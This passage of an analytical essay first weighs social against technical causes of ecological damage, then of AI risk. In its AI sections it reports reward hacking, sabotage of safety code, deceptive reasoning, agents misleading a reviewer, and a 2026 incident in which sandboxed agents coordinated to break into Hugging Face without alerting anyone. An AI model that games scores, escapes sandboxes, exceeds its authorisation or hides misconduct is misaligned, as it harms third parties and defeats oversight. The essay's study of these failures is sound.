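| +2.5% | 7.3% |
| +5% | 9.5% |

Growth makes the job harder, as post-growth writers say. But ending growth of 2.5 per cent removes only 2.3 of the 7.3 percentage points, so an economy that doesn't grow would still have to change how it produces energy, food and buildings.

We can't tell from the identity what caused a change in emissions. *Exploring the driving forces of CO2 emissions in the European Union* uses it to split up emissions and calls economic activity the "main cause" of their increase. The arithmetic shows only that emissions would have been lower if activity had been lower and nothing else had differed. Suppose output rises by 3 per cent, emissions per unit of output fall by about 3 per cent and total emissions stay flat. These figures fit two explanations. Growth may have prevented a 3 per cent cut, or it may have paid for the new power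 stations that made production cleaner, in which case emissions would have been just as high without it.

The letter *T* is also misleading, because a large *T* term is not evidence that the problem is technical. A country can lower its emissions per unit of output without new technology, for example by closing a steelworks and importing the steel, or by taxing carbon until people buy less petrol.

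### Is the economy decoupling from damage?

In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) looked for absolute decoupling, meaning that emissions fell while GDP grew, in 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, after the financial crisis and before the pandemic. They counted the emissions from producing everything a country consumed, so moving a factory abroad didn't lower the country's total, and they required GDP to grow every year. Eleven countries qualified, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year. At that rate, they would take about 220 years to fall by 95 per cent.

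Vogel and Hickel then calculated how fast countries would have to cut emissions. They divided the carbon the world could still emit with a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C among countries in proportion to population. To stay within its share, the average country would have had to cut emissions by 30 per cent a year by 2025. Even Britain, which came closest, would have had to increase its annual cuts from 3.1 to 16 per cent.

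A defender of green growth can accept these figures and still reject the conclusion, because nearly every economy would miss the target, growing or not. A 30 per cent cut requires emissions per unit of output to fall by about 31 per cent if the economy grows by 2 per cent, and by 30 per cent if it doesn't grow. If Britain had kept cutting emissions per unit of output at its old rate of 5.3 per cent a year and relied on a smaller economy for the rest, output would have had to shrink by about 11 per cent a year, slightly more than it did in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the country. Vogel and Hickel would answer that they also want faster technological change, and that a planned reduction would begin with the most polluting consumption. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the choice of what to produce matters more than the growth rate of GDP.

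The conclusion changes with a milder target. According to *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, the United Nations calculates that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 18 per cent between 2025 and 2030, or about 3.9 per cent a year, if warming is to return to 1.5°C or below by the end of the century. With world growth of 3 per cent, emissions per unit of output would have to fall by about 6.7 per cent a year, which isn't so far from what Britain managed. This calculation leaves out the question of fair shares and allows the world to exceed 1.5°C for decades first. Governments aren't on course for even this target, since all their planned measures would cut emissions by at most 8 per cent by 2030.

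Haberl and colleagues (2020) examined 835 peer-reviewed articles in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*. They found that relative decoupling was common and lasting absolute decoupling was rare, although some industrial countries had recently achieved it for carbon dioxide. They concluded that the rates observed so far could not deliver large, rapid cuts, and that countries would also need to limit consumption and enforce absolute targets.

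Advocates of green growth usually reply that a review of past rates can't measure the future effect of cheap solar panels and batteries. This reply has some merit. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) reports that 40 countries significantly reduced their fossil emissions while their economies grew between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. That count isn't comparable with Vogel and Hickel's eleven, because it covers the whole world and a decade that includes the pandemic recession, but the number of such countries is clearly rising.

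The reply works less well for materials and land. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* found ample evidence that no sustained absolute decoupling of resource use had occurred, and that economies with a higher GDP tend to use more raw materials and to occupy more productive land or farm it more intensively. In *A response to Daniel Susskind* (Parrique, 2025), the French economist Timothée Parrique criticises "carbon tunnel vision" and points out that cheap solar panels won't stop deforestation or the spread of microplastics. He adds that electric cars need 2.3 times as many minerals as conventional ones, but this comparison leaves out fuel. A petrol car that uses 1,000 litres a year burns about 11 tonnes of fuel in 15 years, which has to be weighed against the ore for the battery.

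Some economists object that an economy without growth would invent less. In *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (2023), Naudé accepts most of the post-growth case about materials, but argues that decades of slow growth in the West have coincided with fewer new firms, less productive research and fiercer conflict over distribution. The objection has some force, but he is describing economies that tried to grow and failed, and an economy that planned to stop growing may differ. If research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, as he reports, a strategy that depends on a stream of inventions is also riskier.

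### Emissions in 2025 and 2026

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with emissions from oil down 1.9 per cent and those from coal up 0.6 per cent. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range of −1.5 to +0.6 per cent, so a small rise is still possible. Emissions from deforestation, forest damage and peat fires bring the projected total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

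Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the research, attributes about half of the dip to the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil expensive, We Demain reports. His colleague Corinne Le Quéré expects emissions to rebound when the tension over oil ends, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

Post-growth writers can find support in the figures for clean energy. Wind, solar and electric vehicles avoided about 500 million tonnes of additional emissions in 2026, or two thirds of what rising energy demand would otherwise have added. If demand had stayed flat and the world had still built the same equipment, emissions would have fallen by roughly 1.3 per cent, even without a war to reduce them. But with flat demand the world might have built less of that equipment, since companies build many solar farms because they expect people to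 use more electricity.

China, which produces 32 per cent of fossil emissions, is the most important case. Myllyvirta estimates in *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* (2026) that the country's emissions fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025. Electricity demand grew by 520 terawatt hours, while output from solar, wind and nuclear power grew by about 530. Coal-fired generation fell by 1.9 per cent. Earlier pauses in emissions growth coincided with slower growth in energy demand, but this one didn't. The fossil fuel figures imply that the economy grew by about 5 per cent while emissions per unit of output fell by 4.7 per cent.

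At this pace, emissions would only level off. If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year, cutting emissions by 5 per cent a year would require emissions per unit of output to fall about twice as fast. China also missed its 2020–25 target, cutting emissions per unit of output by 12 per cent instead of 18. Its chemical industry, which makes plastics and other products from coal and oil, emitted 12 per cent more in 2025. Experts disagree about whether China's total emissions fell that year. The Global Carbon Project reports that they grew slightly, and Friedlingstein wants five years of data before he says they have peaked.

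In 2026 the oil shock became the main influence on China's emissions. Myllyvirta's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* reports that oil consumption fell by 9 per cent in the second quarter, but total emissions fell by only 1 per cent because coal power was rebounding. Coal use then fell as well, and third-quarter emissions were down 3.1 per cent, according to Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026). The Global Carbon Project projects that China's emissions will fall by 0.9 per cent over the whole year, while India's are set to rise by 4.4 per cent.

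According to Howe (2026), in *Pour la première fois, la baisse de la demande pétrolière*, oil demand in China fell mostly because people switched to electric vehicles, rail and other clean transport, rather than because they stayed at home. The war raised the price of oil, much as a fuel tax would. This would have reduced emissions far less ten years earlier, when few people had an electric car or lorry to switch to, and electric vehicles would have replaced less oil without the higher price.

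### Damage without private owners

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton. By the end of the 1980s it had lost nearly half its area, commercial fishing had stopped, and wind was carrying salt and farm chemicals from the exposed lake bed onto nearby villages. The planners were aware of the danger, and some had calculated that the cotton would be worth more than the fish.

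Between 1948 and 1973, Soviet fleets concealed about 180,000 whale kills from the international body that regulated whaling. The country had little use for most of the meat, but crews earned bonuses for exceeding their target, and a good catch raised the next year's target. The fleets seem to have faced a pressure to "grow or die" even without shareholders or a market.

Such cases count heavily against the view that capitalism alone causes ecological damage, but they don't support a technical explanation, because the planners knew how to grow less cotton and the whalers knew how to catch fewer whales. Nobody downstream could vote the planners out, sue them or publish the figures. The Soviet ministries left other people to bear the damage from meeting the plan, much as the firms Kapp described did in pursuing profit.

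Ecosocialists want to replace capitalism for ecological reasons. Some reply that the Soviet Union was never socialist in the relevant sense. The British Marxist Tony Cliff called it "state capitalist" because officials, not workers, controlled the factories, and military competition with the West forced the country to keep investing. Others, including Foster, point out that Soviet scientists created pioneering nature reserves in the 1920s, before Stalin's purges destroyed much of that movement. Ecosocialists conclude that democratic planning would be different.

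Defenders of the theory can reply that a socialist country that ruined a lake was really capitalist. That might be true, but if every industrial country that ruins a lake counts as capitalist, no lake could ever be evidence against the theory. The reply is stronger when defenders say in advance what would make an economy socialist, such as control by the people who live beside the lake. That version gives up the claim that private ownership is the essential cause. There are also very few large examples to test it on, so there is little evidence for or against it.

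Events after the Soviet collapse make the evidence even harder to interpret. Russian industry was privatised in the 1990s, and the country's carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than a third, but mainly because output collapsed. At the Aral Sea, Kazakhstan finished a dam in 2005 that separated the small northern part from the rest. The water level in the northern part rose and fish came back, although most of the southern part had become desert and the cotton farms upstream kept irrigating.

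### Large gains under the same system

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays a few years later, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped researching substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it several times. Countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it covers, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

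The treaty and the substitutes depended on each other. A ban would have been much harder to accept if there had been no alternative to CFCs for refrigeration, and the economist Eugenie Dugoua found that patents and scientific articles on substitutes rose sharply after the treaty. Governments also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to convert their factories. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that they could sell the replacements. These changes all took place under industrial capitalism.

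A defender of the fundamental-cause theory could point out that many of the replacement gases warm the climate, so the harm returned in another form. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase those gases down too. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call this a cure or an endless series of repairs, but skin cancer rates would be higher without the treaty.

Sulphur dioxide from coal smoke, which causes acid rain and lung disease, is a harder test because coal was central to the economy. The United States capped emissions from power stations in 1990 and let their owners trade permits. Emissions have since fallen by more than 90 per cent. The cap contributed, but rail deregulation had already made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper in the Midwest, and gas later replaced many coal plants.

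The Chinese government made power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. At first many managers left them switched off because running them cost money. The government then monitored the chimneys, fined offenders and paid more for electricity from plants whose scrubbers worked. Satellite data suggest that sulphur emissions fell by roughly three quarters in the decade after 2007, although coal use rose. The same scrubbers had done little before the government enforced their use, but the policy also depended on the country being able to build them.

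Solar panels owe more to industrial policy, the deliberate support of particular industries. Their price per watt has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s, including a fall of about 90 per cent in the 2010s. Public research programmes improved the early cells. Japan then subsidised rooftop systems, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, which created a market large enough for mass production. Local governments in China offered manufacturers land and cheap credit, and the manufacturers built far too many factories and undercut each other. The engineers Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found that research contributed most to the fall in costs from 1980 to 2012, and that larger factories contributed almost as much after 2001.

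The competition that Bookchin blamed for ecological ruin helped make solar power cheap, as did governments that overpaid for it for years. Clean technologies now account for over a third of China's economic growth, according to Malay Mail's *China emissions edge lower, sparking hope of a climate turning point* (2026), so the firms and officials who depend on growth now have a reason to want more of them. The treadmill of economic growth that Schnaiberg described can therefore continue with solar power, at least as far as carbon emissions are concerned.

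### Why fossil fuels persist

Cheap alternatives haven't been enough to stop the building of coal plants. China had 290 gigawatts of them under construction at the start of 2026. Part of the reason is technical, since solar panels produce nothing at night and the grid has to meet the year's highest demand. But Myllyvirta also describes rules that favoured coal. Coal and gas plants were paid for being available, while batteries weren't until a new policy in January 2026. Wind and solar farms also seem to be producing less than they could because the grid is congested, and Malay Mail reports that the grid sometimes favours coal.

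Parrique cites the geographer Brett Christophers, who argues in *The Price Is Wrong* that investors care about profit, which cheap electricity doesn't guarantee. On a sunny afternoon, solar farms all sell at once, which drives down the price they receive. An oil company may therefore earn more from a new field than from a solar farm, even if the solar farm supplies cheaper energy. This is a real social obstacle, and better panels could make it worse. Governments can reduce it without abolishing private firms, by guaranteeing a price or building the solar farms themselves. The lobbying Kemp describes helps explain why governments often don't take these steps.

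Other fossil fuel use has less to do with profit. Parrique notes that electricity provides only about 20 per cent of the energy that people and firms use. Cheap solar power doesn't reduce the fuel that a furnace or lorry burns until someone replaces it with an electric one. In India, demand for electricity and air conditioning has grown faster than clean power. Advertising and the treadmill don't explain why an Indian family buys its first air conditioner, so a theory that blames only powerful interests explains little of this demand.

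### How strong a social explanation the record supports

The evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that social and economic relations contribute to ecological crises. It also shows that capitalism is not the only source of large-scale ecological damage. The claim that only a change in social relations can solve these crises is false for ozone depletion and sulphur pollution, unless every effective regulation counts as such a change. In that case the claim is true but weak, because ordinary regulation would be enough. The claim remains unsettled for total use of land and materials. No large economy has kept growing for decades while steadily using less of both, but nobody has proved that this is impossible.

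Kapp's mechanism fits the cases best. Detergent makers, Soviet planners and Chinese managers who left scrubbers idle all did damage that fell mostly on people who had no say, and binding rules reduced the damage where somebody enforced them. There is also good evidence for theories that blame growth for the fact that clean energy has so far slowed the rise in emissions more than it has reduced them. There is much less evidence that growth must end before emissions can fall. The claim that hierarchy in general is to blame is too broad to test, because there is no industrial society without hierarchy to use as a comparison.

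Whether social relations are the main cause also depends on what technology is available at the time. In 1980, a government that wanted to replace coal could use nuclear power and, if it had suitable rivers, hydropower. Solar panels were too expensive for anything beyond satellites and remote sites, so missing technology was a large part of the problem. By 2026, coal remains in the power system in large part because of market rules, grids, existing investments and political influence, so the social explanation has become stronger as the technology has improved. It is still weak for long-distance flight, because even a government that owned every airline would have no carbon-free airliner for a route such as London to Sydney.

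## Why do many researchers treat AI risk as a technical problem?

Many AI researchers think that nobody yet knows how to build safe superintelligence, no matter who would own it, just as nobody yet knows how to build a carbon-free airliner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this view widely known, told an interviewer that alignment is "a technical problem". *The Artificiality of Alignment*, by the computer scientist Jessica Dai, quotes this remark to criticise it. Dai takes a more precise definition of alignment from Paul Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it lacks the skill to succeed.

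The argument for treating AI risk as a technical problem is roughly that a system can be very capable and still have bad goals, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Developers can't write the right goals into a system directly, so they train it, and training favours whatever behaviour scores well. A very capable system may therefore pursue goals that nobody intended. No step in this argument is about who owns the system or what kind of economy it operates in.

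### Capability and goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. If a programmer reverses one sign in a chess program, so that it rates bad positions as good ones, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Bostrom's own example is a superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

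Some philosophers reply that a being who fully understood suffering would want to prevent it. Bostrom can accept that there are moral truths, as long as a system could know them and not act on them, much as a good con man understands exactly how his victims will feel and still cheats them.

A more practical objection is that the thesis is about whether bad goals are possible, not how likely they are. A brilliant surgeon could be a murderer, but few are. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of decency, and they behave decently most of the time. Still, the thesis removes one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence brings kindness.

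The second step, *instrumental convergence*, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. Some things, including money, computing power and staying switched on, are useful for nearly any goal. Suppose a system earns one point for each day's work over 100 days, and each morning somebody has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off permanently. It will earn about 63 points on average. If it spends the first day disabling the switch instead of working, it will average about 98. The calculation is the same whether it earns the points for making paperclips or for doing cancer research.

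The example assumes a system that adds up its points over a long period and understands what the switch does. A system that tries only to answer the next question well gains nothing by disabling the switch. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a class of simple environments, the best way to pursue most goals is to keep many options open, which usually means staying on. But the theorem applies to systems that pursue a goal perfectly, which no training method produces. Whether real systems behave this way depends on what they learn.

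### What training selects

A modern AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes its goals by hand. Training changes the numbers a little at a time to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Dai explains that to train a chatbot, a company has people or another AI compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company uses its predictions to improve the chatbot. This process rewards answers that the second model rates highly, which may not be the good answers the company wants.

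Developers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its score in a way they didn't intend. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would require finishing the race. Instead, the program drove in circles in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

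If a full lap takes a minute and passes 20 targets worth 10 points each, it earns 200 points. Circling in the lagoon and hitting three targets every six seconds would earn 300 points in the same minute. With those figures, better training would only make the program circle more reliably. The Soviet whaling crews, though human, did something similar with their catch targets.

A model trained with a correct score may still learn the wrong goal. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) describes *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the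 researchers put it somewhere else, the program often ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end.

The researchers rewarded the program for getting the coin, which was what they wanted. But going to the far right earned the same score in every training level, so training could not favour one goal over the other. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem considerably. That fix is easy if developers already know which two goals the program has confused. For a very capable system, the worrying confusion is between "behave well" and "behave well when someone is checking". Both goals would earn the same score, because developers can score only the behaviour they check.

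### Experiments on misalignment

Recent experiments show how hard it is to predict what large language models learn. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In some, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original model almost never gave such answers.

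Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model stayed well behaved, so the code alone did not cause the bad behaviour. In the original experiment, training seems to have changed something more general, perhaps the kind of character the model portrays. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour in a model that had gone wrong in this way. Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples on purpose, so their result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

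Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it got worse on tests of quite different behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive about half the time.

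The usual remedy, further training on conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks by using software. This is roughly what one would expect if training had taught the model to behave well only in settings like those the researchers had scored. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case worked better. The model still cheated, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

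Anthropic's experiment supports treating AI risk as a technical problem. The model learned sabotage although nobody set out to teach it, and a simple change in wording prevented most of the sabotage without any change in who owned the model or why. The experiment is weaker as a forecast, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks that rewarded cheating.

If the missing ingredient is knowledge, AI might help to supply it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time.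 They could continue for up to 48 hours and see one another's results. The researchers measured success on each test as

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 80 per cent, the method has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. For each failure, the researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

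For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven failures that these people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their results.

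In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised the model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Anthropic was testing its own products.

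Mitigation can also leave most of a failure in place. In comparison runs on flattery, the complete set-up closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that can already be measured, and they didn't check whether the gains survive long training on other tasks. They were looking for cheating by the agents and caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight attempts included efforts to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve each method. Technical remedies therefore look promising where developers can score the behaviour they want, but developers also needed the least help in those cases.

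### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some agents found that they could leave messages in a service that supplied software packages, and others found the messages. Agents then reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

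The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't be exploited in the required way. These agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Most of the agents that joined the attack at its busiest time were looking for information about the scorer.

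OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the break-in could not have raised their scores.

In their recorded reasoning, the agents repeatedly identified the attack as outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. A few declined to join, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no agent alerted one.

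Instrumental convergence fits only part of the behaviour that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. Agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is close to Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents would seek resources. Their prediction that agents would try to preserve themselves fits less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help others, and one reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational. Perhaps agents that pursue a shared goal care about preserving the group, but nobody predicted that.

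OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, so training reinforced the method. According to OpenAI's technical report, such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model in the incident. This explanation relies on OpenAI's own account, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Its team also had only six days on site, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI redact non-public information.

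OpenAI's conduct is the other part of the explanation. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of the package service. The company repaired it and resumed testing two days later, although the leaders of the response still didn't understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

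OpenAI later examined what had made the break-in more likely and what might have prevented it:

| Possible change | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that no model had ever solved | These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board |
| Give agents less time to reason | Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board |
| Use the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get | The tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in a later test |
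| Monitor the agents' reasoning during tests | The company's current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

According to the figures in the first row, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. None of the changes required a scientific discovery. The company already had monitors for other work but didn't run them on these tests, much as Chinese managers once left their scrubbers switched off. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* concludes that safeguards failed and that the incident is not a sign of an imminent AI takeover.

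That reading is reasonable, but it explains only why nobody stopped the agents. The company needed the safeguards because it had unintentionally trained a model that kept attacking systems after identifying the attack as unauthorised. As with the poisoned river, removing either factor might have prevented the harm. The estimates for the monitor may also be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

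### A technical diagnosis with a political remedy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the most pessimistic version of the technical diagnosis. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, and can't read a system's goals from the numbers that make it up. They compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, a superintelligence might want something only loosely related to what its developers rewarded. They add that developers couldn't learn from the first serious failure because nobody would survive it.

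Yudkowsky and Soares say that this would happen whoever built the system, even a careful company, a government or a charity, as long as the methods resembled today's. They want an international treaty instead of reliance on better engineering. The treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, put advanced computer chips under supervision and allow states to destroy a secret data centre by force if nothing else works. In the book, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. In a 2026 statement quoted by Großmann, the institute says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment.

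So the people who hold the technical diagnosis most firmly propose one of the most far-reaching political remedies. As with phenylketonuria, the remedy is of a different kind from the cause. MIRI thinks that only collective restraint can work until the missing knowledge exists, which is a temporary version of the no-other-cure claim. But it doesn't ask anyone to abolish private ownership or economic growth.

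The diagnosis also affects whether a treaty is realistic. Suppose a government values being first to a safe superintelligence at 20 units and the loss from a catastrophe at 100. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, building is worth the risk when

20 × (1 − *p*) > 100 × *p*,

which means when *p* is below about 17 per cent. A government that believes MIRI's estimates has no reason to build, even if a rival does. Like the people at the concert, it would gladly accept a common rule. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects to gain 14 units and is more like the owner of the noisy bar. MIRI therefore has to persuade governments of a technical claim before its political remedy can work.

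Many alignment researchers think the chance is much lower than MIRI does. They can point out that developers have found and reduced many failures in current systems, and that failures so far have been visible and survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods tested on systems too weak to escape may not work on the first one that can. Neither side has a superintelligence to test, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't settle the matter. They show that alignment methods often work but sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw.

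Großmann doubts that alignment can be solved at all. He cites proofs that checking even simple properties of some neural networks is impractically hard in the worst case, and that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will cause harm. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning may teach it to hide that reasoning. If he is right, a halt until someone solves alignment would never end. But engineers can't prove that an aircraft will never crash either, and people still fly. The proofs only rule out a universal guarantee, so MIRI could accept a high standard of evidence instead. The comparison with aircraft also helps MIRI, because aviation became safe by investigating crashes. Großmann's claim that even aligned systems could do serious damage is a separate matter.

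### Would it happen under any economic system?

Some evidence of misalignment comes from research done under weak commercial pressure. OpenAI was a non-profit organisation when its researchers wrote about the boat race, and Langosco and colleagues had no product to sell when they ran the coin experiment. So small systems, at least, became misaligned even without commercial competition. A state planning office that trained its AI by scoring outputs would have the same problem.

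It doesn't follow that the danger would be equally great everywhere. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that misalignment can arise "irrespective of developer intentions". They also list competitive pressure and corporate indifference among the things that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. The two statements are compatible, because a disaster requires more than misalignment:

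*P*(disaster) = *P*(someone builds it) × *P*(misaligned, if built) × *P*(nobody stops it, if misaligned).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 in a hasty society, the risk is their product, 13.5 per cent. If they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in a cautious society, the risk is 1 per cent. Misalignment, the second probability, is only one and a half times as high in the hasty society, but the overall risk is more than thirteen times as high. These figures are invented, but the Hugging Face incident shows why the last probability matters. The model's tendencies were the same in late June as in July, and a decision to stop testing could have prevented them from causing any harm outside the company.

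If MIRI is right that the second and third terms are both close to 1 for a superintelligence, the risk is about 90 per cent in the hasty society and 50 per cent in the cautious one. Ownership and incentives then affect the risk almost entirely by influencing whether anyone builds the system. If alignment is merely difficult, they affect the risk at every stage, for example by influencing how long developers test the system and how they respond to an alarm. People who disagree about whether AI risk is a social problem may therefore be disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

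We can't tell from the incident how much commercial pressure contributed. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response to the early signs, and nobody outside the company knows whether staff let the test continue on 27 June because of haste, inexperience or an honest misjudgement.

Social relations may also help explain why the knowledge is missing. Dai argues that the methods AI companies call alignment are very well suited to making products that people will pay for. In her view, comparing pairs of answers is close to what companies have long done with focus groups, and it teaches a chatbot to sound good. She thinks this research may not address the most dangerous problems, though she doesn't consider it worthless. DuPont's search for substitutes for CFCs similarly slowed when regulation looked unlikely. How long airlines wait for a carbon-free airliner also depends partly on who pays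 for the research.

Dai was writing about early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and companies have since published work on sabotage and deception that is unflattering to their products. They also have a commercial reason to fix such failures, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other companies. Her explanation would be much weaker if a publicly funded laboratory with computing power like OpenAI's but nothing to sell found it just as hard to train agents that stop when a task is impossible.

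## Could AI that does what its owners want still be disastrous?

If researchers found a reliable method of alignment and every AI company adopted it, no agent would break into another company unless somebody wanted it to. Some writers think the outcome could still be very bad for most people, and Pueyo thinks the owners of the machines would suffer too.

His thought experiment assumes that engineers have solved the technical side of alignment. Superintelligence then arrives in an extreme *neoliberal* economy, where governments mainly create and support markets and otherwise don't interfere in them.

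### Selection for firms that pay nobody

Pueyo starts with bookkeeping. For all the firms in an economy taken together,

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

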